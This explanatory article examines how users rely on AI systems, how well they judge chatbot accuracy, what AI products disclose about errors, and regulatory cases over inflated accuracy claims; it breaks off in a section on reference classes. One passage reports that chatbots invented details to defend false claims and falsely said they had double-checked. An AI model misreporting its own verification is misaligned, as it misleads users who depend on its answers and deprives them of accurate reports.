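# Telling users how often an AI system is wrong, and whether it changes how they rely on it

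## What does it mean to rely on an AI system to the right degree?

AI systems such as chatbots sometimes give wrong answers, and most people who use them don't know how often. Researchers in human–AI interaction, a field between psychology and computer science, study how people decide whether to follow these answers and whether better information about errors would help them. For example, a man with a headache asks a chatbot how many paracetamol tablets he can safely take in a day. He can follow the chatbot's answer, ignore it, or read the leaflet in the box before deciding.

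Reliance is how far a user's decision follows the system's output. The man over-relies if he follows the chatbot's number when it is too high. He under-relies if he dismisses the number when it is right, and so leaves his headache untreated. Verification means checking an output against another source before acting on it, as he would by reading the leaflet. The chatbot's error rate is the share of its outputs, within a stated set of tasks, that are wrong, and its accuracy is the remaining share. A chatbot that gets 8 of 100 questions about medicines wrong has an error rate of 8% on those questions, but its error rate on questions about tax may be very different. Professionals face the same problem. UW–Madison School of Pharmacy's *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (2026) describes a study of OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, whose errors about medicines included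 a dangerously high dose.

Trust is an attitude and reliance is something a person does, though everyday talk treats them as the same. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, distinguish the two because people also follow a system to save time or effort. A man who has lost the leaflet for his medicine and finds the pharmacy shut may distrust a chatbot and still take the dose it gives.

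### Judging by the outcome or by the odds

The usual definition of appropriate reliance is following the AI system when it is right and not when it is wrong. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, object that nobody can apply this rule at the moment of deciding. They imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, following the AI is sensible, but if the AI turns out to be wrong, the same choice counts as over-reliance under the usual definition. The same problem arises when two loan applicants have identical files and the AI makes the same prediction for both. If one repays and the other defaults, relying on the AI was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, even though nobody could have distinguished the two cases beforehand.

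Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance. They prefer a strategy-graded version, in which reliance is appropriate if the person follows the AI whenever it can be expected to do better than the person would alone. This is the standard a user can act on, and information about error rates could help by giving the user a basis for that expectation. Fok and Weld admit that the strategy leads to poor decisions if people misjudge how accurate they and the AI are. Experimenters, who know the correct answers, still mostly grade by outcome. Over-reliance and under-reliance are also defined by outcome, so a single instance of either doesn't prove that anyone decided badly.

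### Two meanings of calibration

A person's expectations of an AI system are good when they are well calibrated. The word "calibrated" has two uses, and the first describes the system itself. Many AI systems compute a confidence score for each output, and the scores are calibrated when they match the success rate. Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) explain in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* that if a perfectly calibrated model gives an event a probability of 0.9, the event should occur in roughly nine out of ten similar cases.

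The other use concerns the user, whose belief is calibrated when their estimate of how often a system is right matches how often it is right. The idea goes back to John Lee and Katrina See's work on automation. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) describes their "calibrated trust" as confidence that tracks a system's actual capabilities and limits. Calibrated trust can be high or low. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) makes clear that it depends on the relation between trust and capability. Someone who correctly expects a poor chatbot to be wrong half the time is therefore perfectly calibrated.

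A system can have calibrated confidence while its users have badly calibrated beliefs, because users usually don't see its confidence scores. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "model confidence", the probability that a language model assigns to its chosen answer, from "human confidence", a reader's estimate, based on the wording alone, that the answer is right. In the paper's invented example, a model answers a multiple-choice question with C, at a confidence of only 0.46, and explains its choice. A person who reads the explanation puts the chance that C is right at 0.95, but the correct answer is A. The reader might have hesitated if they had seen the model's score. Users can also have accurate beliefs about a system whose stated confidence is badly calibrated. A pharmacist who has checked several hundred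 of a chatbot's answers may know that it is right nine times in ten, even if it labels every answer "99% sure".

All of this assumes that somebody can establish which outputs are correct. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) objects that nobody can do this for most large decisions, and that an AI may also shift a user's beliefs and goals, which changes the benchmark for judging its advice. The objection seems right for questions with no answer to check against, such as whether to leave a job, and it is hard to say what an error rate for career advice would count. Error rates and calibrated belief do apply to questions that have such an answer, like the paracetamol question, which the leaflet settles.

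### A rate for the system and a signal for the answer

A product can inform its users about errors by giving an overall rate, such as "8 out of 100 answers about medicines are wrong", or by attaching a confidence signal to each answer, such as a percentage, a word like "probably", or a colour.

Suppose a chatbot has answered 100 questions about medicines and 8 of the answers are wrong. A user who knows only the overall error rate has equal reason to doubt each answer. Now suppose the chatbot marks 20 of the answers "unsure", and 6 of the 8 wrong answers are among them. The table shows how many errors a user would catch by checking different numbers of answers, assuming that checking a wrong answer always reveals the error.

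| What the user knows and does | Answers checked | Wrong answers found, out of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the overall rate, checks nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Knows the overall rate, checks 20 answers at random | 20 | 1.6 on average |
| Knows the overall rate, checks everything | 100 | 8 |
| Sees the "unsure" marks, checks those answers | 20 | 6 |

The overall rate is accurate, and a user who believes it is perfectly calibrated, but it doesn't show which 8 of the 100 answers are wrong. The marks give a rough indication, because 78 of the 80 unmarked answers are right, compared with only 14 of the 20 marked ones.

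Well-calibrated scores don't guarantee this kind of help either. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe a system that is right 60% of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. Its scores are perfectly calibrated but useless for telling right answers from wrong ones, an ability they call discrimination. A chatbot that adds "I may be mistaken" to everything has the same defect. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also warns that a model can be calibrated on average while giving right and wrong answers the same confidence. Real scores tend to discriminate somewhat, but not perfectly. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong on 25% of questions. To reduce its errors to 5% by withholding the least confident answers, it also had to withhold 52% of its correct answers.

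An overall rate does help a user decide whether to use the system for this sort of question at all. If the chatbot is right more often than the user would be, following it is a reasonable default. But as Fok and Weld point out, a person who always defers to a system because of its past performance can never do better than the system alone. To do better, the person needs some way to tell when the system is likely to be wrong. One way is a confidence signal. Another is a failure description, which states the kinds of task on which a system tends to err. For example, experienced photographers let the camera set the exposure but override it in snow, because they know that automatic exposure goes wrong there.

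### From message to decision

For any of these messages to improve a decision, the user has to take it in and form a belief about how often the system is wrong. That belief has to make them doubt the answer at hand enough to check it. The check then has to uncover the error, and the user has to act on what they find.

In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of research on wrong answers from conversational AI, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) name the later steps. They define scepticism as recognising that a response may be inaccurate or may need checking, verification as checking it against one or more other sources, and reliance as whether the response affects the user's decision. Each can occur without the others. The man with the headache may doubt the number but go by it anyway because it is two in the morning. He may reject it without looking anything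 up. Or he may check and learn nothing, because he picks up the leaflet for a different strength of tablet or asks a second chatbot that repeats the mistake. Because a check can fail in these ways, Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish attempted from successful verification.

They also describe two ways users become sceptical of an answer. Something in it may look wrong, such as a figure that contradicts what the user already knows. Or the user may know that answers of a certain type, such as doses or citations, are error-prone and worth checking even when they read well. A failure description directly provides this second kind of knowledge. An overall error rate gives no reason to doubt one answer more than another, so any scepticism it produces has to be general.

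The difficulty of checking an AI's answer depends on the task. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that reports whether a maze has a way out. If the AI gives only a yes or no, a person has to solve the maze to check it. If it also draws a path, the person can quickly confirm a yes by tracing it, but a faulty path doesn't prove that no path exists. A link to a trustworthy source can similarly make a chatbot's answer easier to check, although the check may not be worth the effort.

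Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, argue that the remedy for poor reliance depends on whether a person's belief about the AI or their choice is at fault. A person who misjudges how often an AI is right may lack the figure, and telling them the AI's accuracy on test cases might fix that. A person who knows the figure and still chooses badly may need an incentive, or a design that makes them think before deciding. Researchers who record only the final decision can't tell these two problems apart. Blanchard and colleagues found that nearly all studies measure reliance, but few directly measure scepticism or verification.

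### How experiments measure reliance

Most experiments borrow their set-up from older research on how people take advice. A participant answers a question, sees the AI's answer, and may then revise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found this sort of multi-step order in 20 of them. Three measures are common:

- Agreement is the share of final answers that match the AI's.
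- Switching looks only at the questions on which the participant and the AI first disagreed, and is the share of these on which the participant went over to the AI's answer.
- Accuracy is the share of final answers that are right, whoever thought of them first.

Agreement is the crudest measure, because it mixes people who followed the AI with people who thought the same thing anyway. Counting switches avoids that problem but ignores whether switching was a good idea. An invented example shows what each measure misses. Ruth and Tom answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. On the first try each gets 70 right, and the AI gets 80 right. Each disagrees with the AI on 30 questions, where the AI is right on 20 and the human on 10. Each agrees with the AI on the other 70, and 10 of those shared answers are wrong. Ruth and Tom each switch on 18 of the 30 disagreements. Ruth has some sense of when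 the AI is right, so 15 of her switches are improvements. Tom switches at random, and 12 of his switches are improvements.

| Measure | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI | 88 of 100 | 88 of 100 |
| Switching after a disagreement | 18 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Accuracy of final answers | 82 of 100 | 76 of 100 |
| Right first answers given up for the AI's wrong one | 3 | 6 |
| Wrong first answers kept against the AI's right one | 5 | 8 |

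The two score the same on agreement and switching but differ in accuracy. The accuracy scores show that Tom would have done better to copy the AI throughout, but not why.

Guo and colleagues offer a way to find out. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of going with the AI when the two disagree:

reliance level = Pr(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's own answer)

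For both Ruth and Tom this is 60%. If they could tell perfectly when the AI was right, they would switch on 20 questions and score 90. With only 18 switches, the best possible score is 88. Both therefore lose 2 points by following the AI slightly too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. Ruth loses another 6 points, and Tom another 12, by following it on the wrong questions, which is discrimination loss. (The original framework expresses both losses as fractions of the most that combining person and AI could add, here the 10 points between 80 and 90.) Telling users the AI's overall error rate can raise or lower their reliance level, but Tom could recover most of his lost points only with information about individual cases.

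Studies count over-reliance differently, so their figures need some care. Ruth ends up giving 13 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, but she had already given 10 of those before she saw the AI's answer. On the older view that Raees and Papangelis describe, all 13 are over-reliance. A newer view excludes cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, which leaves 3. For numerical estimates, where exact agreement is rare, researchers often use the weight of advice, which is what fraction of the way a person moves towards the AI's figure. Someone who first guesses 40, sees the AI's 60 and settles on 55 has moved three quarters of the way.

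None of these measures records whether users checked the answers, and they fit chatbots poorly. People often ask a chatbot a question because they have no answer of their own, so they have no initial answer to switch from. They may also use one sentence of a long reply and ignore the rest, or adopt a view gradually over ten exchanges. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that researchers who study information-seeking should also track whether users open the sources and what follow-up questions they ask. Someone who follows nearly every answer and opens no source may be over-relying even if the usual measures show no problem.

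## How accurate do people think AI is, and how often do they check it?

People who read a chatbot's answer together with its explanation tend to overestimate the chance that the answer is right. Steyvers and colleagues measured the size of this overestimate in experiments with 301 people in the United States. Two older models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, answered multiple-choice exam questions ranging from high-school to professional level, and a third model, GPT-4o mini, answered short trivia questions. For each model, the researchers then selected about 350 questions, spread as evenly as possible from low to high model confidence.

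Each participant got 40 questions. For each one, they saw the model's answer and explanation, but not its confidence score, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. Participants with exam questions then gave their own answer. In the first experiment, 122 participants read the models' default explanations.

The researchers scored the estimates on calibration error and discrimination. To find the calibration error, they grouped estimates of similar size and compared each group's estimates with the share of answers that were right. If readers gave about 90% to a group of answers and 60% of those answers were right, the gap for that group is 30 points. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size. The discrimination score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance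 and 1 is perfect.

| | GPT-3.5, exam questions | PaLM 2, exam questions | GPT-4o mini, trivia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, model's own confidence | 10.4 points | 15.4 points | 14.1 points |
| Calibration error, readers of default explanations | 26.4 points | 29.1 points | 16.5 points |
| Calibration error, readers when wording matched confidence | 15.0 points | 22.5 points | 11.1 points |
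| Discrimination, model's own confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Discrimination, readers of default explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Discrimination, readers when wording matched confidence | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

On the exam questions, readers' estimates of the model's accuracy were far off, mostly because they were too high. On trivia, readers were only slightly worse calibrated than the model, so the evidence of a large gap between them comes mainly from the exam questions. On both sets, readers were poor at telling the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones. Readers who rated their own knowledge of an exam subject highly were no better at judging the model's answers on it.

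Part of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. They were selected to give an even spread of model confidence, which brings in more hard questions than usual. GPT-4o mini got 63% of the selected trivia questions right, against 85% of the 5,000 they came from, so a reader who knew its usual accuracy would have overestimated its accuracy on the selected questions. But this can't explain the result for PaLM 2, which got 50% right on the selected questions and 51% on the full set. Its readers had the largest calibration error.

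### Longer explanations and less certain ones

In the second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write nine versions of each explanation. Each version expressed one of three levels of confidence in the answer ("sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure") and was either long, short or just a statement of certainty with no reasons. For GPT-3.5, the typical long version was 115 words and the typical short one was 34.

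Readers' accuracy estimates closely followed the wording of the answers, and were lowest for answers worded as uncertain. Readers also gave higher estimates to longer explanations, although the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones (discrimination was 0.54 for the long versions and 0.57 for the bare statements).

The researchers then asked what would happen if the wording matched the model's real confidence. UC Irvine (2025), in its announcement of the study, describes the wording as linked to that confidence, but no participant used a system that worked this way. Any question could appear with any wording, and the researchers afterwards kept only the responses where the wording happened to fit the model's confidence. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept "not sure" explanations only where the model's confidence was 0.65 or lower. The matched results in the table are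 clearly better than those for default explanations, but they somewhat overstate the benefit because the researchers chose the cut-offs that gave the best scores on the same data. Averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, the figures for GPT-3.5 were a calibration error of 20.3 points and a discrimination score of 0.65, which is still an improvement.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence improved participants' beliefs but did not make their answers more accurate. Across the exam questions, they gave the model's answer 82% of the time and scored about as well as the model did. Most didn't know enough about the subjects to replace an answer they doubted, and they had only their own knowledge and the model's reply to use. People who could check a textbook might have done better.

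### Guessing from one answer to the next

Outside experiments, few people put a probability on each answer. They see how a chatbot does on a few questions and infer what else it can do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind these inferences the human generalisation function. They write b(x | f) for a person's belief that model f will answer question x correctly, and b(x | x′, f) for the same belief after the person has seen the model's answer to another question, x′. The effect of seeing that answer is the difference:

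change in belief = b(x | x′, f) − b(x | f)

The researchers collected 18,972 such pairs of estimates, on questions from 79 kinds of task. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people's beliefs didn't change, so the researchers concentrated on pairs that were likely to change them. They also trained a small language model to predict when people would change their minds. It predicted that people revise their belief 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one. People think no better of a model's chemistry after it gets a basic question about colour right, but they are more likely to change their view of its chemistry if it gets the question wrong.

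This is a sensible way to judge a person, since somebody who can do university physics can almost certainly do primary-school sums. It works badly for a system that can solve problems people find hard and still fail at ones they find easy. Llama-2, a model from 2023, calculated an economic quantity correctly but failed a basic arithmetic question. It also kept track of who was playing where in a football match, then failed on an almost identical problem. In both cases, people who saw the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

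A more capable model can therefore be worse for its users. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic, and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. Suppose a user has ten questions of each of the three types. If she realises that the first model can only do arithmetic, she asks it just those ten questions and gets ten right answers. If she assumes that the second model can do all mathematics, she asks it all thirty and gets ten wrong answers.

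The researchers also tested how well people's predicted beliefs matched the performance of eight models, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.57, when right and wrong answers counted equally. When a wrong answer counted 99 times as much as a right one, it narrowly came last, with 0.379 against 0.392 for the best of the small models. All eight models are long out of date, and people may have learned to generalise differently since. Newer systems make fewer mistakes, but a user who has seen one solve a hard problem still has to guess whether it will solve an easy one.

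### Survey figures on checking

For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. In the most quoted figure on checking, 66% of employees reported having relied on AI output at work without evaluating it. Desmarais (2025), reporting the survey for Euronews, wrote that most employees admit they don't fact-check AI results before using them.

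The 66% includes every employee who didn't answer "never" when asked how often they had used AI output without checking its accuracy. Of all the employees, 24% said "rarely" and 42% said "sometimes", "often" or "very often". Asked separately how often they verify the accuracy of AI output before using it, 56% said most of the time or always, and only 4% said never. The two results are compatible, because a person who nearly always checks may still have skipped it once. If the same employees answered both questions, at least 22% of them said that they check most of the time or always and also that they had used output without checking it.

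The other common figure, 31%, comes from a survey by the consulting firm EY (2025) of 15,060 people in 15 countries. The Decoder's *Americans are among the least likely to review or edit AI-generated output* presents it as the share of people worldwide who review what AI produces, compared with 24% in the United States, and EY's own slides do the same. But these are the shares who agreed that they *have to* check AI results to make sure they are accurate and reliable. People may feel they have to check but not do it, or check out of habit without feeling obliged to. Agreement may also partly reflect disappointment with the output. South Koreans were the most likely to say they had to check (42%) and the least likely to say that AI understood exactly what they needed (61%).

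Self-reports have further limits. Gillespie and colleagues warn that employees may understate their careless use to look good, and they may overstate how often they verify for the same reason. "Verify" can mean opening a source or just rereading the answer. A single figure combines answers that need checking with ones that don't, such as a birthday poem, and doesn't show whether the checks found errors. Conversation logs don't depend on memory or candour, but they miss checks made outside the chat.

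Surveys can show which attitudes and habits go together. Gillespie and colleagues found that employees who trusted AI more reported less critical engagement with it, a measure that covers verification and other habits, such as thinking about ethics. Employees who knew more about AI reported more critical engagement. Those with AI training also reported more of it than those without (53% against 40%), but they reported more careless or inappropriate use too (63% against 46%). Training may make people better at noticing their own lapses, or it may make them bolder. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations, or establish that trust stops people from checking.

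### Doubters and diligent checkers

Some people may rely on AI too little. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, found that about half don't use chatbots, and that a majority of these non-users give possible inaccuracy as one of their reasons. Avoiding chatbots is under-reliance only where a chatbot would have done better than whatever they use instead. The most common major reason for not using one, though, was lack of interest.

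Steyvers and colleagues found more direct evidence. When their participants overruled the model on exam questions, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. The model was less accurate on these questions than usual, but participants would still have done slightly better to follow it.

Many users trust AI less when more is at stake. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, asked 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, mostly open-ended questions about chatbot answers that sound plausible but are false. One respondent trusted the information completely when it was "ok to be wrong", but only "70-80%" when it had to be correct. This is a sensible rule for deciding when to check, although taken literally it confuses how accurate the chatbot is with how accurate the user needs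 it to be. High-stakes uses are becoming more common. In EY's *As AI moves from advice to authority, who defines its limits?* (2026), 26% of people reported describing symptoms to an AI and asking what might be wrong, up from 19% a year earlier.

About half of the users Ryser and colleagues surveyed said false answers had not changed their trust, while 31% reported a significant loss. Some of those who lost trust seem to have learned about false answers only from the example in the questionnaire, and one wondered whether to stop using ChatGPT altogether.

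Users can only learn from the errors they notice. More than half of those who had come across false answers said they recognised them by the poor quality of the content, but users who rely on this sign will miss errors that read well. Even a user who catches every mistake needs to see a fair number of answers to judge accurately how often the AI is wrong. If a chatbot is wrong 8% of the time and its errors are independent, 43% of users will see no error in their first ten answers.

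At the far end, some people distrust chatbots and check them regularly but keep using them. Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, interviewed 36 graduate students working at an American research university, 35 of whom used chatbots. They describe a cycle in which a student runs into a failure, such as a false answer, and adopts a precaution, such as a routine for verifying output. The student then finds a reason to accept the remaining risk, often the time saved or the fear of falling behind colleagues, until the next failure restarts the cycle. The students were a small and unusual group whose work demands accuracy, so the study provides little evidence of how common such habits are.

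## What do AI products tell users about their errors now?

Chatbots and AI search tools tell users that answers can be wrong, but not how often. ChatGPT's standard notice, as quoted by Blanchard and colleagues, reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes". Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, call such warnings ubiquitous on the major platforms. The warnings are general, so users see the same words whether an answer is right or wrong.

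Users who want to know more can read the companies' help pages, including OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, Anthropic's *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?* and Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, which covers the AI-generated summaries in Google's search results. ITPro's *Microsoft plans tweaks to Copilot terms* quotes the bluntest wording, which is in the terms of use for Microsoft's assistant Copilot.

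| Product | Where the wording appears | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Notice in the product | "ChatGPT can make mistakes" |
| ChatGPT | Help page | "Confidence isn't reliability" |
| Claude | Help page | Users "should not rely on Claude as a singular source of truth" |
| Google AI Overviews | Help page | "AI Overviews can and will make mistakes" |
| Copilot | Terms of use | "Don't rely on Copilot for important advice" |

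The help pages are more specific than the notices. OpenAI's page lists typical errors, including invented quotes and citations and overconfident answers to ambiguous questions. Anthropic's page warns that Claude may get confused about current events. These are basic failure descriptions, but none of the three pages gives an error rate. The man with the headache would learn that he should verify important information, but not whether the chatbot gets doses wrong once in ten times or once in ten thousand.

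ChatGPT's notice was longer in 2023, when it warned of "inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". In *ChatGPT should include inline tips*, Willison called this a massive understatement, because the chatbot would also invent details to defend a false claim and say it had double-checked. The old wording was little more specific than today's, since "people, places, or facts" covers almost any claim.

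Terms of use are also meant to put the legal risk of errors on the user. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (2026) compares several companies' terms. OpenAI's state that output may "in some situations" be inaccurate, and Anthropic's state that use of its services is "solely at your own risk". Copilot's described the product as "for entertainment purposes only", a phrase that Microsoft has since said it needs to update. It isn't clear how much such wording protects a company. Blanchard and colleagues cite a case in which a tribunal held Air Canada responsible after its chatbot misled a customer, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

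Where a warning appears also affects whether users see it. In November 2025, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Notice* reported that Google was testing a larger notice at the bottom of its AI Overviews, with the words "Double-check important information". According to the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*, the Guardian found a few months later that warnings on health questions appeared only after the user clicked "Show more", and then below all the extra text in a smaller, lighter font.

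### What people say they want from a notice

In May 2025, researchers from Google and the Ad Council Research Institute asked 1,503 people in the United States what they thought of possible notices (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*). Respondents read sample texts and highlighted words they found helpful in one colour and words they found unhelpful in another.

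Respondents preferred instructions to admissions that AI makes mistakes. In one sample notice, four people liked "Verify the results" for every one who disliked it, while the ratio for "AI can make mistakes" was only 1.5 to one. Kelley and colleagues recommend that companies avoid vague, repeated warnings, at least for regular users, and give clear advice on checking instead. Since 70% of respondents already thought that generative AI makes mistakes at least sometimes, most of them would probably learn nothing new from a reminder.

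The exercise measured whether people liked a text, not whether it changed what they believed or made them check the product's output, and people may dislike a warning that works. They also liked phrases such as "constantly improving", and Kelley and colleagues recommend that companies describe how their models improve over time. Such a phrase could easily raise trust, but users can't learn from it how often the product is wrong today.

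Some respondents asked for the missing error rate. One wrote, "I would want to know how frequently AI is wrong." Another asked which categories were more reliable and what percentage of errors were found. Others wanted to know how to check an answer quickly, since a slow check would defeat the purpose of using AI.

### Links and coloured highlights

The most common help that AI products give with a single answer is a link to a source. Common Sense Media's *Google Search* notes that both AI Overviews and AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, cite sources within the text. Google's *View related sources from Gemini Apps* describes a Sources button for its chatbot Gemini, though not every answer has one. A link gives the user no reason to open the source for one answer rather than another, so it isn't a confidence signal.

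Gemini used to have a button that ran a Google search on the statements in an answer. An earlier help page, Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, describes how the tool highlighted statements in green if the search found similar content and used orange to flag possible disagreement. Microsoft's *Google Gemini* presents the tool as a good example of the design guideline "Make clear how well the system can do what it can do". The current help page no longer mentions the tool.

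Even a green highlight didn't mean a statement was true, because a search can find a page that repeats the same mistake. Users also had to press the button first, so the tool could only help people who had already thought of checking.

Without such a tool, users have to judge from the answer itself whether it is correct. Common Sense Media (2026), a US non-profit that reviews technology for families, found that Claude can confidently state incorrect information "without any signal that something needs to be verified". Turning on web search didn't reliably fix the problem.

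### The decline of medical disclaimers

A chatbot can also put a warning in the answer itself, for example by saying it is not a doctor. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, measured how often this happens. They collected 500 medical questions of the kind people type into search engines, 100 in each of five categories, and put each question three times to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted a disclaimer only if the answer said outright that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so "consult your doctor" didn't count.

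GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2022 that was tested, included a disclaimer in 26.3% of its answers. The average was 12.4% for models from 2023, 7.5% for 2024 and 0.97% for 2025. Two of the four models from 2025, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, gave no disclaimers.

The direction is clear, but the starting point rests on a single model, and the yearly averages hide large differences between models. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, from 2024, included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. Sharma and colleagues ran all their tests in early 2025 through developer interfaces, so their study compares older and newer models, not what patients saw in each year. An app may add its own fixed notice around the answer.

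The decline in disclaimers could make little difference to answers about the safety of medicines, which rarely had them to begin with. GPT-3.5 Turbo put disclaimers in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but in only 0.3% of those about the safety of medicines. If disclaimers had marked where errors were likely or dangerous, answers about doses should have had more of them.

Sharma and colleagues also tested models on medical images and found that models with more accurate diagnoses tended to give fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). This doesn't show that accuracy was the reason, because newer models tend both to be more accurate and to give fewer disclaimers.

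The researchers want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to the seriousness of the question and the harm a mistake could do. Adapting the disclaimer seems more promising than putting one in every answer. If the disclaimer is more urgent for an overdose than for a mild rash, users at least learn when a mistake would matter most, though not how likely one is.

### Who has to publish an accuracy figure?

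Companies publish error rates on particular tests, mostly in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. They write these reports for specialists. A lay reader would have to find the right report, work out what each test measures and guess whether its questions resemble their own.

The EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured it (Article 15). High-risk systems include tools for screening job applicants and AI components of some medical devices. The instructions must be clear to "deployers", the organisations and professionals that use the system in their work (Article 13). A hospital would therefore receive the figure, but neither article obliges it to pass the figure on to patients. An ordinary chatbot that someone at home asks about headaches will usually fall outside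 the high-risk category.

These duties don't apply yet, because a 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 50 of the Act covers a wider range of products, but Blanchard and colleagues describe it as requiring that users be informed and that AI-generated content be identifiable. Identifying an answer as AI-generated doesn't tell users how often such answers are wrong.

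### One error in 100,000

US authorities have acted against companies whose published figures they considered misleading. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sold an AI system that summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. At least four major Texas hospitals were using it. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. The Texas Attorney General (2024) announced a settlement with the company and said an investigation had found its figures "likely inaccurate".

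The advertised rate is clearly expressed as a count out of a total, but a reader also needs to know what counts as "severe" and whether the 100,000 are summaries, sentences or single facts. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that Pieces had produced more than 5.4 million summaries. If the rate counts summaries, at most about 54 in 5.4 million would have a severe error, but there could be many more if it counts sentences.

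So low a rate is also hard to prove. Suppose reviewers check a random sample of summaries and find no severe error at all. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1 in 100,000, they would need to have checked about 300,000 summaries, because

(1 − 1/100,000)^300,000 ≈ 0.05

If the true rate of severe errors were 1 in 100,000, a sample of that size would have about a 5% chance of containing none.

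The settlement requires Pieces either to explain clearly what its metrics mean or to have a third party substantiate them, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The company must also disclose known or reasonably knowable harms and possible misuses of its products, and may not make unsubstantiated claims about their accuracy (Rangel, 2024, *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation*). The requirements run through 2029. According to the attorney general's announcement, Pieces also agreed to make sure hospital staff understand how far they should rely on the product.

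Pieces denied any wrongdoing. It told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the press release misrepresented the agreement. The attorney general's announcement gives doctors good reason to doubt that rate but doesn't provide a corrected one.

### Ninety-eight per cent, or a coin toss

Workado sold a tool that judges whether a person or an AI wrote a text, and claimed it was over 98% accurate on all types of text. *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) sets out the complaint against the company by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had learned to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy and similar text. Tests put the tool's accuracy on non-academic text at around 53%.

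A customer who believed the 98% figure would have had little reason to check the tool's verdicts. A teacher or editor who acted on those verdicts could have accused an honest writer of cheating, and might have felt quite sure of the accusation because of the false figure.

Under the order, Workado may make claims about how well its detector works only if it has "competent and reliable evidence" when it makes them, and it must keep that evidence. The proposed version also required the company to post a description of the evidence on its website within a day of making a claim, which would let buyers see which texts a new figure covers. The FTC has since given the order final approval. However, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) notes that the rules on what counts as adequate evidence for such claims are still developing.

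Both cases began with a company that had published an error figure. A company that says only that its product can make mistakes has no figure to defend, so its lawyers have a good reason not to want one published. It can still make reassuring claims without numbers. Search Engine Journal reports that when the Guardian criticised AI Overviews on health, Google replied that the "vast majority" were factual and helpful, and that their accuracy was "on a par" with other search features. That description could fit a product that is wrong once in ten answers or once in a thousand.

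## What is the error rate a rate of?

Even an exact error rate is ambiguous unless the user knows its reference class, the set of cases it covers. When nobody names the class, people assume different ones.

### A 30% chance of rain

Weather forecasts have had this problem for decades. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what that forecast means. The choices were rain in 30% of the region, for 30% of the time, or on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the third, that when conditions are like today's, at least a trace of rain falls the next day in 3 out of 10 cases.

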